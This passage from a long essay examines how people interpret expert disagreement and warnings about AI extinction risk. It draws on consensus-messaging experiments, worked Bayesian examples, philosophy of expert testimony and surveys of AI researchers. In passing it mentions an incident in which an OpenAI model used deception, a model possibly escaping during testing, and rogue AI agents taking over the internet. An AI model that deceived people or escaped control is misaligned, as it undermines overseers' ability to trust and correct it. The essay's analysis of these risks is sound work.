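| Raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, the comments made people see much less agreement than the votes showed, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On automation and the minimum wage, the comments made little difference, because people could already see that the economists were divided.

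Experts are divided about AI extinction, as they are about the minimum wage, whereas they largely agree about the carbon tax. Koehler's results therefore suggest that a reporter who quotes one worried researcher and one unworried one will do little harm to readers who know about the division. The quotes would have more effect on readers who think nearly all researchers are worried.

Experts can also look more divided than they are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8 percent, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 percent. Someone who hears one of these experts warn about cyberattacks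 and another about disinformation may mistake a disagreement about which danger is most pressing for one about whether AI is dangerous.

### How little dissent it takes

A small minority of dissenting experts can have a large effect on public support for policy. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*) varied the share of experts said to agree about an environmental problem, using figures such as 60, 80 and 98 percent. Even modest dissent reduced support for action. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate, and they conclude that the public assumes experts are nearly unanimous unless told otherwise.

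That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Learning from and about scientists*, in which Americans put the consensus among climate scientists at 78 percent on average, and only 12 percent put it at 95 percent or higher. People who assume 78 percent should be reassured to hear 98 percent. Perhaps people don't think about dissenters until they hear a figure below 100 percent and realize that some exist.

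The dissenter may not need strong credentials either. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp, contrarian arguments lowered perceived consensus even when the mainstream view appeared beside them, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds 'bothsidesism' in journalism undermines science* (2022) applies this finding to news coverage of COVID-19. If the finding also holds for AI, a columnist who calls the fear of extinction absurd could create as much doubt as LeCun.

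Imundo and Rapp also found that when people then read a statement about which side had the weight of the evidence, the loss of belief disappeared, and some beliefs became stronger than before. This seems to conflict with Koehler's finding that exact vote counts did not undo the effect of two quotes, but Koehler made a different comparison, between people who saw both the votes and the quotes and people who saw only the votes. A statement about the weight of the evidence can strengthen belief more than a contrarian weakens it and still leave belief lower than if people had read the statement without the contrarian.

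### Showing people the experts

Another idea is to show people the experts' opinions one at a time. Psychologists have found that people who read about a gamble with a 90 percent chance of winning tend to give too much weight to the 10 percent chance of not winning. When they learn the odds by playing repeatedly, they tend to give it too little. Telling people that "97 percent of scientists agree" may therefore draw too much attention to the other 3 percent.

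Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues (2018), in *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*, showed some people ten screens of ten silhouettes, each with initials and a label showing whether that expert agreed. Other people read the percentage in a sentence. Among 161 Britons, the silhouettes worked no better than the sentence. Among 300 Americans, the silhouettes raised perceived consensus more, but did not produce a reliably larger change in people's own beliefs. Harris and colleagues suspect that the Britons could not raise their estimates much further, since those who read the sentence already put the climate consensus at about 92 percent.

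The public already learns what AI experts think one person at a time, through the news, but the news overrepresents a few famous people with strong views. Koehler cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalized from him to other guards, even though they knew he was unusually cruel. Viewers of a debate between a frightened researcher and a scornful one may likewise conclude that the field is evenly divided, whatever the true split is.

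### Incompetence, bias or a hard question

People who notice that experts disagree may wonder why. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 Americans to consider seven forecasts each, from a set of 56 in areas such as health, crime and economics. One forecast was whether there would be a cure for most types of cancer in 50 years. Participants rated how often experts disagree about such things and how complex and random the subject is. They also rated how knowledgeable, competent, biased and willing to admit uncertainty its experts are. The researchers then looked at which of these ratings went with more perceived disagreement.

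| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement |
|---|---|
| Lower scores on reasoning tests | Less competent experts |
| Little claimed knowledge of the subject | Less competent experts |
| Some or a lot of claimed knowledge | More biased experts |
| Higher scores on reasoning tests | A more complex subject, more randomness and more biased experts |

Only people who did well on the reasoning tests linked disagreement to the difficulty of the question, and they linked it about equally to bias. People who thought they knew a subject did no better on those tests than people who thought they didn't.

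These are correlations among the average ratings of 56 forecasts, so they don't show that disagreement makes people suspicious. People who already think a field is full of vested interests might assume that its members disagree. If the pattern applies to AI, though, suspicion of motives should be most common among people who feel well informed. In March 2026, 45 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI.

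### What agreement tells people about the experts

Agreement can also look suspicious, because a field might reach 97 percent agreement through shared bias rather than skill at finding the truth. In the main experiment of *Learning from and about scientists*, 847 of the 2,545 participants considered five scenarios, in which 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. For each scenario, they rated their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides, all from 0 to 100.

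Belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points for each additional percentage point of consensus among scientists, or about 11 points as agreement went from 50 to 97 percent. Each additional point of consensus also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11.

The researchers estimated that 45 percent of the effect on belief came through these judgments of the scientists, mostly of their skill. In two further samples, the share was 40 percent (521 people) and 9 percent (1,446 people). Credibility matters, but its share of the effect varies so much between samples that the often-cited 40 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. The estimates depend on assumptions about what causes what, because the researchers varied the level of consensus but not what people thought of the scientists' skill.

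About a quarter of the participants became less convinced, on average, as the consensus grew. When it rose from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent lowered their belief. That may be mostly noise, since about half would do so if they were placing the slider slightly differently each time. Still, it fits an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen, as reported by Gustafson and Rice. In that experiment, stronger consensus raised support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among people who didn't, possibly because it confirmed their suspicion of collusion.

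The researchers tested two texts, and both did little to change how biased the scientists seemed. Some participants read a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points across all levels of consensus. Others read about the institutions that keep scientists' biases in check. An AI company may have similar difficulty reassuring people about its motives.

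### Whether the messenger matters

Suspicion of motives would matter most if people believed the same warning less when it came from someone they distrusted. The experiments have found little sign of this. In their experiment on AI's environmental effects, Brodeur and colleagues measured beliefs and many other outcomes. Whether the information came from a scientist or a news outlet significantly affected only one of them, people's preference for a fridge with AI features. With that many outcomes, this difference could easily be due to chance.

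Harris and colleagues found the same when they varied who reported the consensus. For Americans, the source was either a Harvard professor or a newspaper columnist of a kind that people in a pilot study had rated untrustworthy. The columnist raised perceived consensus as much as the professor did.

However, none of these messengers was selling anything, whereas listeners may think the head of an AI company profits from his warning. Zhang's Chinese experiment includes AI companies among its sources and varies whether the risk is visible, so it could show whether people rely more on the source when they can't see the danger themselves.

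In March 2026, 47 percent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University said the people leading AI development do not represent their interests, up from 37 percent in April 2025. Only 5 percent in each poll said they do. The share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54 to 46 percent, so most of the 10-point increase probably came from people who previously had no opinion.

The question was about interests, though, and someone can think Altman doesn't represent hers and still believe him when he says his technology is dangerous. People tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interests. In an experiment on climate change, for example, Republicans who defended the scientific consensus were more persuasive than other messengers. An AI executive's warning could be more persuasive for the same reason, but only if listeners think it hurts him.

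People dispute whether AI executives' warnings are sincere. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former tech executive Steve Dowling calls the warnings part fundraising and part self-justification, with probably a little ego mixed in. The article mentions that Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. It also allows that the executives may be honest, and Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, says that some in business think their concern is genuine. Whether listeners take the warnings as a sales pitch or a sincere admission will depend on which of these views they accept.

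Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) report in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that Americans think less of AI scientists than of climate scientists because they doubt AI scientists' prudence, not because they suspect them of being especially biased.

### When the warning is the dissenting view

In the climate experiments, most experts raised the alarm and the dissenters were reassuring. On vaccines, the majority is reassuring, since nearly all experts say that vaccines don't cause autism and a few dissenters say that they do. Koehler describes studies in which newspaper articles that gave both views made readers think experts were less certain about vaccines, and Gustafson and Rice report that such coverage also increased doubts about vaccine safety. Disagreement therefore weakens whichever claim people had taken as settled, which can make them more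 worried rather than less.

The effect of disagreement about AI should therefore depend on what people assumed beforehand. Someone who supposes that companies wouldn't sell a dangerous product will find it alarming that hundreds of researchers think otherwise. Someone who has heard only from frightened researchers may be relieved to learn that LeCun disagrees with them. Disagreement can also push people further apart. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which news of scientific disagreement made vaccine supporters more supportive and opponents less so. Opinion on AI is already dividing by party, so the same could happen there.

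People may also give more weight to the more serious warning. In *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, when a government agency and an AI system issued conflicting warnings about a disaster, people tended to follow the graver one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

what the listener takes experts to think = v × graver estimate + (1 − v) × milder estimate

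Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and another at 0, and let v be the weight a listener gives to the more pessimistic view. If she weighs them equally (v = 0.5), she takes the experts' combined estimate to be 10 percent. If she is more cautious (v = 0.75), she gets 15 percent. The median respondent in the AI Impacts survey started at 11 percent, so the first weighting would make such a person slightly less worried and the second would make them more worried.

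Disaster warnings may be a poor guide to AI, because people who receive one have to decide right away whether to act, for example by leaving their homes, while people who hear a warning about AI usually only have to form an opinion. The little evidence on AI points the other way, since respondents in the AI Impacts survey became less worried when counterarguments followed the argument for danger.

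### Forecasts without precedent

Some of these findings probably apply to AI better than others. People are likely to explain disagreement about AI in similar ways, since Dieckmann and colleagues included forecasts of things that had never happened, such as a cure for most cancers, and whether a forecast looked six months or 50 years ahead made no difference. The effect on attitudes is probably small for AI too, since the estimate comes from many topics.

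The remedies for false balance don't carry over as well to AI extinction. Koehler could give his readers an exact count of votes, and Imundo and Rapp could say which side most of the evidence supported, but no such statement would satisfy both sides here. The paragraph on the history of climate science worked by describing a field with a long record, and forecasts of AI catastrophe have a much shorter one. People can't decide whether Hinton or LeCun is the better judge by checking which of them was right last time.

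Listeners who distrust an executive's motives can look at events instead, as Engagious's focus groups did with the Hugging Face incident. They can take an incident seriously without trusting the executive, though it doesn't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

None of the experiments reproduces the mix of sources the public hears. Warnings about AI come from company heads, their competitors, professors and people who have just resigned, sometimes in the same week. When Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, some people could have concluded that the risk must be serious if such rivals agreed, while others could have concluded that the whole industry stood to gain.

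## What a listener should conclude from expert worry

Experiments and polls measure how people respond to warnings, but not how they ought to respond. A listener who can't check the arguments can still treat experts' alarm as evidence. A rash is evidence of measles because people with measles get rashes more often than people without it. Similarly, experts' alarm is evidence of danger if they are more likely to express it when AI is dangerous than when it isn't, and evidence of fast progress if they are more likely to express it when progress is fast.

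### One alarm

Suppose a listener starts with a 40 percent chance that AI progress is fast and a 30 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and thinks that neither makes the other more likely. She guesses that an expert will almost certainly sound the alarm if both are true, may overlook the danger if progress is slow, may mistake fast progress for danger if AI is safe, and will occasionally worry when neither is true. The inputs in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own.

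| Situation | Chance before the alarm | Chance that an expert sounds the alarm | The two multiplied | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and dangerous | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 0.8 | 0.096 | 33% |
| Fast only | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | 0.3 | 0.084 | 29% |
| Dangerous only | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 0.4 | 0.072 | 24% |
| Neither | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | 0.1 | 0.042 | 14% |

The products add up to 0.294, which is the overall chance of hearing an alarm. Dividing each product by 0.294 gives the last column. Adding the rows that belong together then gives her new beliefs:

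fast = (0.096 + 0.084) ÷ 0.294 ≈ 61%

dangerous = (0.096 + 0.072) ÷ 0.294 ≈ 57%

So she should expect faster progress even after a warning that mentioned only danger, because she assumes that fast progress makes experts more likely to speak up. Suppose she thought instead that speed made no difference to them, and that they warned with probability 0.4 when AI was dangerous and 0.1 when it wasn't. A warning would then leave her probability of fast progress at 40 percent and raise her probability of danger to 63 percent. The 2023 extinction statement may be closer to this case, since people with very different timelines could sign it.

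The likelihood ratio is a quick way to see how much an alarm is worth. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For danger:

chance of an alarm if AI is dangerous = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56

chance of an alarm if AI is not dangerous = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18

likelihood ratio = 0.56 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3.1

The ratio for speed is 0.45 ÷ 0.19, or about 2.4. If experts sounded the alarm whatever the facts, both ratios would be 1 and the listener would learn nothing, however frightened the experts looked. If an alarm raises her estimates, the lack of one has to lower them, so an expert who looked into AI and stayed calm should lower them to 31 percent for speed and 19 percent for danger.

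Evidence for one conclusion also slightly weakens the other. If she later learns from another source that progress is fast, her estimate of the danger should fall from 57 to 53 percent, because fast progress alone partly explains why the expert was alarmed.

This competition becomes much stronger if companies also warn in order to sell. Suppose the chance of an alarm when progress is fast but AI is harmless is 0.7 instead of 0.3. One alarm then raises the listener's probability that progress is fast to 72 percent, but her probability that AI is dangerous to only 41 percent. If she then learns that progress is fast, her probability of danger drops to 33 percent, barely above where she started. On these numbers, the hype critics are right to doubt the danger but would be wrong to doubt the speed, because a warning that works as advertising is still good evidence of fast progress.

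Treating speed and danger as unrelated beforehand was a simplification, since many people think fast progress leaves less time to make AI safe. A listener who shares that view might give danger a 45 percent chance if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow, which keeps her overall estimate at 30 percent. The original alarm would then raise her estimates to 69 percent for fast progress and 63 percent for danger.

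### How a novice can judge an expert

The alarm probabilities describe how experts behave, and the listener has to get them from somewhere. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert too. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that such trust is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

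1. the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what third parties think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice can't check most of what an expert asserts, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them. Soares answered objections for half an hour at Harvard, which is evidence of this kind, though a debate with a committed opponent such as LeCun would have been a harder test.

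Credentials show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. Hinton and LeCun both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which shows that they understand neural networks but by itself is no reason to favor one over the other.

Interests are easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofits but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. By analogy, AI companies deserve the most suspicion when they are reassuring, though a warning that helps sell the product deserves some too. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, as when researchers habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders to win funding. A safety organization that decided the danger was small might have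 trouble raising money, and an AI company that decided its technology was overrated certainly would.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Novices can therefore check a prediction after the event even if they could never have made it. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction this way, but experts who warn of catastrophe usually make nearer-term claims too. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 mostly did not come true, while the AI Security Institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had reported about Mythos Preview.

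*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper, is more pessimistic. It accepts that novices can't settle the issue for themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them a better justified judgment. That is a fair worry about AI, where the usual credentials certify a different skill and nearly everyone has a stake. But the worked example doesn't require precise inputs. A listener who can't tell whether an expert is three or five times more likely to give a warning when AI is dangerous than when it isn't still has a reason to raise her estimate of the danger.

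### Two alarms, or one alarm twice

Suppose a second expert also sounds the alarm. How much this should matter depends on how he came to be worried.

| The second expert | Fast | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, with the same probabilities as the first | 76% | 78% |
| Copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently | 66% | 64% |
| Always copies the first | 61% | 57% |

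For the first row, the listener multiplies each situation by its alarm probability a second time. The last row is the same as for a single alarm. Goldman proves the general point by writing down what the second expert adds for someone who already knows about the first:

second expert's likelihood ratio = chance that he agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ chance that he agrees with the first if it is false

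A guru's followers are certain to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so even a million of them add no evidence that he is right. The same is true of followers who copy him only 80 or 40 percent of the time, provided they are no more likely to copy him when he is right. Goldman therefore thinks a novice shouldn't automatically side with the larger group. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise her to believe the creationists.

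A second expert's agreement adds evidence if he might have caught a mistake by the first. He could have his own evidence, or he could have checked her reasons for flaws. Suppose the first expert is right five times out of six, and the second adopts her answer unless he finds a mistake, which he does half the time when there is one. If he agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises from 83 to 91 percent.

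People's judgments can depend on one another even if the people have never met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that millions of people judge the sex of a chick by how it struts, and that one woman judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the woman says "female", an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions have in effect applied one test. Barnett proposes asking whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. If the second person was certain to agree with the first, the second person's agreement adds no evidence.

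### The follower as a judge of experts

In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady argues that Goldman's proof that a follower's opinion never counts relies on an illegitimate assumption. He defends, with qualifications, the practice of counting experts. Alves and Posselt explain his reasoning with weather forecasts in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. Many sensible people may believe a forecast only because they trust a particular meteorologist. They can be bad at forecasting and still be good at recognizing good forecasters, so their trust is evidence about how good that meteorologist is.

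Suppose the listener in the worked example thinks the first expert is equally likely to be competent or hopeless. A competent expert sounds the alarm with the probabilities in the original table, and a hopeless one sounds it 30 percent of the time whatever the facts. The first expert's alarm then raises her probability of fast progress only to 51 percent and of danger only to 43 percent. Then someone who knows nothing about AI, but can always tell a competent researcher from a hopeless one, checks the first expert, finds him competent and repeats his alarm. The listener should now raise those probabilities to 61 and 57 percent.

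Barnett would add that the new evidence comes entirely from the second person having checked the expert. If the listener already knew that the second person had checked the expert and approved of him, the listener would learn nothing more from hearing that she shared his worry. This seems right, and it makes Coady's disagreement with Goldman smaller than it looks. A follower's agreement can add evidence only if she chose her guru with some care.

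Coady grants that Goldman's principle contains an important truth, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Once a few have made the same choice, the next person can reasonably follow them even if her own information points the other way. Her information then never becomes public, and the agreement of a thousand people may reflect only what the first two or three knew.

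An open letter could easily produce a cascade. The organizers of the 2023 statement approached a few prominent researchers first, and later signatories could see that Hinton had signed. Someone reading the list can't tell which researchers had worried for years and which signed because Hinton did. By Barnett's test, the most informative signatures are those that would have surprised someone who knew only the earlier names. Company heads' signatures were more surprising than those of safety campaigners, although a shared commercial interest would make them less so. Signatories with no background in AI, such as Bill McKibben, are in the position of Coady's sensible people. Their names add some evidence if they looked into who the worried researchers were, but very little if they only trusted the list.

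An expert's public estimate can also include other experts' opinions. According to *Experts are highly concerned*, a web page arguing that AI is dangerous, Hinton himself puts the risk above 50 percent but lowers his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent because other experts disagree. Suppose his own estimate is 50 percent and his critics' is zero. A listener who weighs both sides equally should get 25 percent. If she instead averages the critics' estimate with 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's public range, she gets 7.5 percent because she has counted the critics twice. Journalists could prevent this by asking experts what they would think if they had never heard anyone else's opinion.

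Independence also matters for interpreting the experiments on consensus messages. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2016), in *Public reception of climate science*, note that researchers had paid little attention to formal results on how much people should believe several sources, given the sources' reliability and independence. They use these results to work out what the experiments have and have not established about bias in the public's response. Someone who changes her mind only slightly after hearing that most experts agree may be ignoring good evidence. But if she thinks the experts aren't very reliable, or that they all learned the same thing from the same few people, a small change is correct. Hearing about Hinton's warning for the fifth time shouldn't change her mind at all. Small effects in experiments on AI warnings therefore don't prove that the public reasons badly.

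### Experts on something that doesn't exist yet

Goldman's definition of an expert is hard to apply to future AI. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can use them to answer new ones. In his weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and arguments others have put forward, whether or not the expert's own conclusions are right. When the main question is whether AI that doesn't exist yet will escape human control, a listener can establish only that someone is an expert in the weaker sense.

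Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, argues that no job or credential makes a person an expert on when AI will transform the world, because the question draws on subjects including AI research, neuroscience, economics, history and probability theory. He particularly objects to relying only on AI researchers, which he compares to asking solar or oil companies to predict climate change. Karnofsky discloses that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind many of the reports he relies on. Since he wrote, panels such as LEAP have begun to build the specialist field he found missing.

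Lazar, Howard and Narayanan make a similar point about dangers in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, their reply to the 2023 statement. The reply was published by Howard's organization, fast.ai, which holds that planning for a future with AI requires expertise from many disciplines. If the greatest risks come from the people who control AI, as they write in the subtitle, a political scientist may know as much about those risks as an engineer.

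A listener can split a warning into separate claims. When Amodei wrote that a swarm of rogue AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, he made one claim about what AI agents will soon be able to do and another about how well the world's computers could withstand them. He runs a company that builds such agents and is as well placed as anyone to judge the first claim. Security engineers at banks and telephone companies may know more about the second. Economists can help judge his estimate of the damage in dollars.

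A listener should also notice when a warning from some experts is presented as the judgment of experts as a whole. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which examines predictions of long-term technological change, describes how António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, responded to the 2023 statement by saying that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat to humanity's existence on par with nuclear war. He presented the signatories' view as if the whole field shared it, when the field was divided.

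### Who ends up being worried

People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a strong reason to work on AI safety, while people who find the idea silly work on something else. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, sees this as a major reason to doubt the case for existential risk. He quotes a discussion in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, in which someone compares the field to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning. A neuroscientist who thinks the fears about AI are baseless won't spend years perfecting her rebuttal, so anyone she debates will seem to have better arguments.

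The person who made this comparison acknowledged that it doesn't show the field is wrong. Defenders of evolution were right, and they also built up a stock of answers to creationists.

In the terms of the worked example, selection pushes the likelihood ratio of a safety researcher's alarm toward 1, because worried people choose the job. Suppose that she would sound the alarm with probability 0.95 if AI were dangerous and 0.9 if it weren't. Her alarm should then raise the listener's estimate of the danger only from 30 to 31 percent, while an announcement that she was no longer worried should lower it from 30 to 18 percent. The reverse holds for a cheerful company founder, whose alarm is more surprising than his reassurance.

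Surveys of experts can't easily show whether learning about AI safety makes them more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they read more. But people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried, or stop early because they find it unconvincing. Following the same researchers for years, starting before they had read anything on the subject, would help settle the question.

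The people who build AI are also a selected group, since anyone terrified of it is less likely to join an AI company and more likely to leave one. Hinton is a useful case because he worked on neural networks for decades before he became alarmed, so fear of AI did not draw him to the field.

News organizations also select which experts the public hears. Suppose ten experts judge independently, with the probabilities in the original table, and reporters quote only those who are alarmed. A listener who hears an alarm then learns only that at least one of the ten was worried. There is a 65 percent chance of that even if AI is neither fast nor dangerous, so her estimates should rise only to 46 percent for speed and 35 percent for danger. If she found out that the other nine had examined the question and were not worried, her estimates should fall to 17 and 4 percent, well below where they started.

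This last result depends on assuming that silent experts are calm, which is often a mistake. Hendrycks said in 2023 that many researchers expressed worry only in private, and an employee may keep quiet to protect her job. The arithmetic still shows why a quote from one frightened expert is weak evidence unless the listener has some idea how many others the reporter could have quoted.

### Insiders and people who pay to speak

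An insider's alarm may rest on something nobody outside the company has seen, such as an unreleased model. His fears should then follow the facts more closely than an outsider's, so his warning has a larger likelihood ratio. But the listener can't examine what he saw, and several insiders at one company probably saw the same things. Amodei and Coxon both worked at Anthropic, so their warnings in September 2026 should count for less than two independent warnings, unless they had disagreed about what the evidence meant.

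Private information about a model also becomes public fairly quickly, as it did within two months for Mythos Preview, so a listener who distrusts the company can often wait for it. Waiting doesn't help if the danger arises inside the lab before release, for example if a model escapes during testing.

Personal sacrifice makes an expert's alarm stronger evidence only if it deters people with bad reasons for speaking more than people with good ones. Suppose, in the worked example, that the sacrifice makes every expert half as likely to speak, so that the alarm probabilities become 0.4, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.05. One alarm still leads to 61 and 57 percent, because all the ratios are the same. People often treat sacrifice as a sign of sincerity, and it is natural to take Hinton more seriously because he left Google. Resigning does screen out salesmanship fairly well, since a person who leaves a company,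 and gives up any shares he hasn't yet earned, gains little by making its products look powerful.

Quitting a well-paid job is weaker evidence against motives other than money, because a resignation post can bring an audience of millions and the admiration of people who already agree. A sincere expert can also be wrong. Giving up the job shows that he believes in the danger, but not that he formed the belief well.

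### Deferring and discounting

The case for deferring to worried experts is that most people have nothing better to go on. Hardwig, quoted by Alves and Posselt, thinks that being rational sometimes means accepting what an authority says without being able to criticize it. Karnofsky argues that a firm consensus about AI could take too long to form. He compares the situation to a world in which greenhouse gas emissions had begun only recently and climate science did not exist yet. It would be foolish, he says, to let emissions grow for decades until the new field reached agreement. He also thinks that taking an idea seriously is the best way to attract critics who might refute it.

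When experts disagree, a listener who wants to defer to them still has to choose which ones. Simply choosing the worried ones assumes the answer. Karnofsky argues that people should investigate the danger and be willing to act without a consensus. They can do both without deferring to the worried experts, even if they think the most frightened ones are exaggerating.

The case for discounting expert worry is that it reflects the community it comes from as much as it reflects AI. Besides selection, Sempere points to social pressure. He notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and suspects that leaders there treat agreement as a mark of rationality. He writes that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. He also distrusts long chains of reasoning built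 on vague concepts, and thinks estimates of 70 or 80 percent for a catastrophe within our lifetimes are probably incorrect.

However, ignoring the alarm completely would be right only if experts were equally likely to sound it whether or not AI was dangerous, and few critics would claim that. Any discount for selection and social pressure also has to apply to experts who offer reassurance. Researchers at an AI company have colleagues and salaries that make it easier to believe the work is safe.

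Some reasons for discounting expert worry have also weakened since January 2023, when Sempere wrote that he suspected worries about cunning strategies and self-improvement came from older ideas of AI and might not apply to near-future systems. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model used deception, was far from a takeover, but it makes at least the first of these worries seem less outdated.

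Sempere still put the chance of doom at about 10 percent, and thought the gap between his estimate and the higher ones made little practical difference. It made him slightly more concerned about other dangers and more favorable to measures such as bunkers, which would help against several kinds of catastrophe, including ones nobody has thought of.

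## What AI experts as a whole believe and how accurate they have been

Sempere offered his 10 percent as a skeptic's estimate, but it is twice the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). When asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, respondents gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

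The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers. If the lower half of the answers averaged 2 percent, for example, the upper half would have averaged about 30 percent. So a figure for "the experts" combines the answers of many people who think catastrophe is a remote possibility and a smaller group who think it quite likely.

### How the wording changes the answer

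Grace and colleagues asked different researchers different questions about extinction. They also asked nearly everyone to assume that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say what the long-run effects would be.

| What researchers estimated the chance of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
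| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causing extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction by AI of any kind, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median probability twice as high. YouGov's respondents similarly worried more about extinction by nuclear weapons than about extinction in general. Naming a cause seems to make a danger more vivid to experts as well as the public.

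The question format may have a larger effect. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who had first seen the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so their answers may depend less on the format, but nobody has shown how much less. The 5 percent estimate is best read as "small but not negligible".

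### Who answered

Only 15 percent of the researchers with working email addresses replied. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and may not have opened the survey. The arithmetic shows how much this could matter. About 41 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance on the question with the lowest such share among the three about extinction. If the people who stayed away were half as likely to do so, the figure for the whole field would be:

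0.15 × 41% + 0.85 × 20.5% ≈ 24%

If none of them would have, it would be 6 percent.

The bias may be smaller than that, because the invitation described the survey vaguely, giving unworried researchers no particular reason to ignore it, and everyone was offered $50. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But they compared traits such as where people studied, and the opinions of those who never answered remain unknown. At least one prominent invitee did decline because of the content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he chose not to take part after reading the questions.

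Dietterich complained that many questions came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, objected that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

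The criticism of the assumption applies to the broad question in the table's last row, which produced the lowest mean, but not to the three questions about extinction. Van Erven's point is stronger, since a respondent who has never thought about a mechanism still has to write down something, and 5 percent is an easy number to choose.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The best-known figures for expert opinion therefore predate most of the progress of the past three years.

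### Three percent or forty

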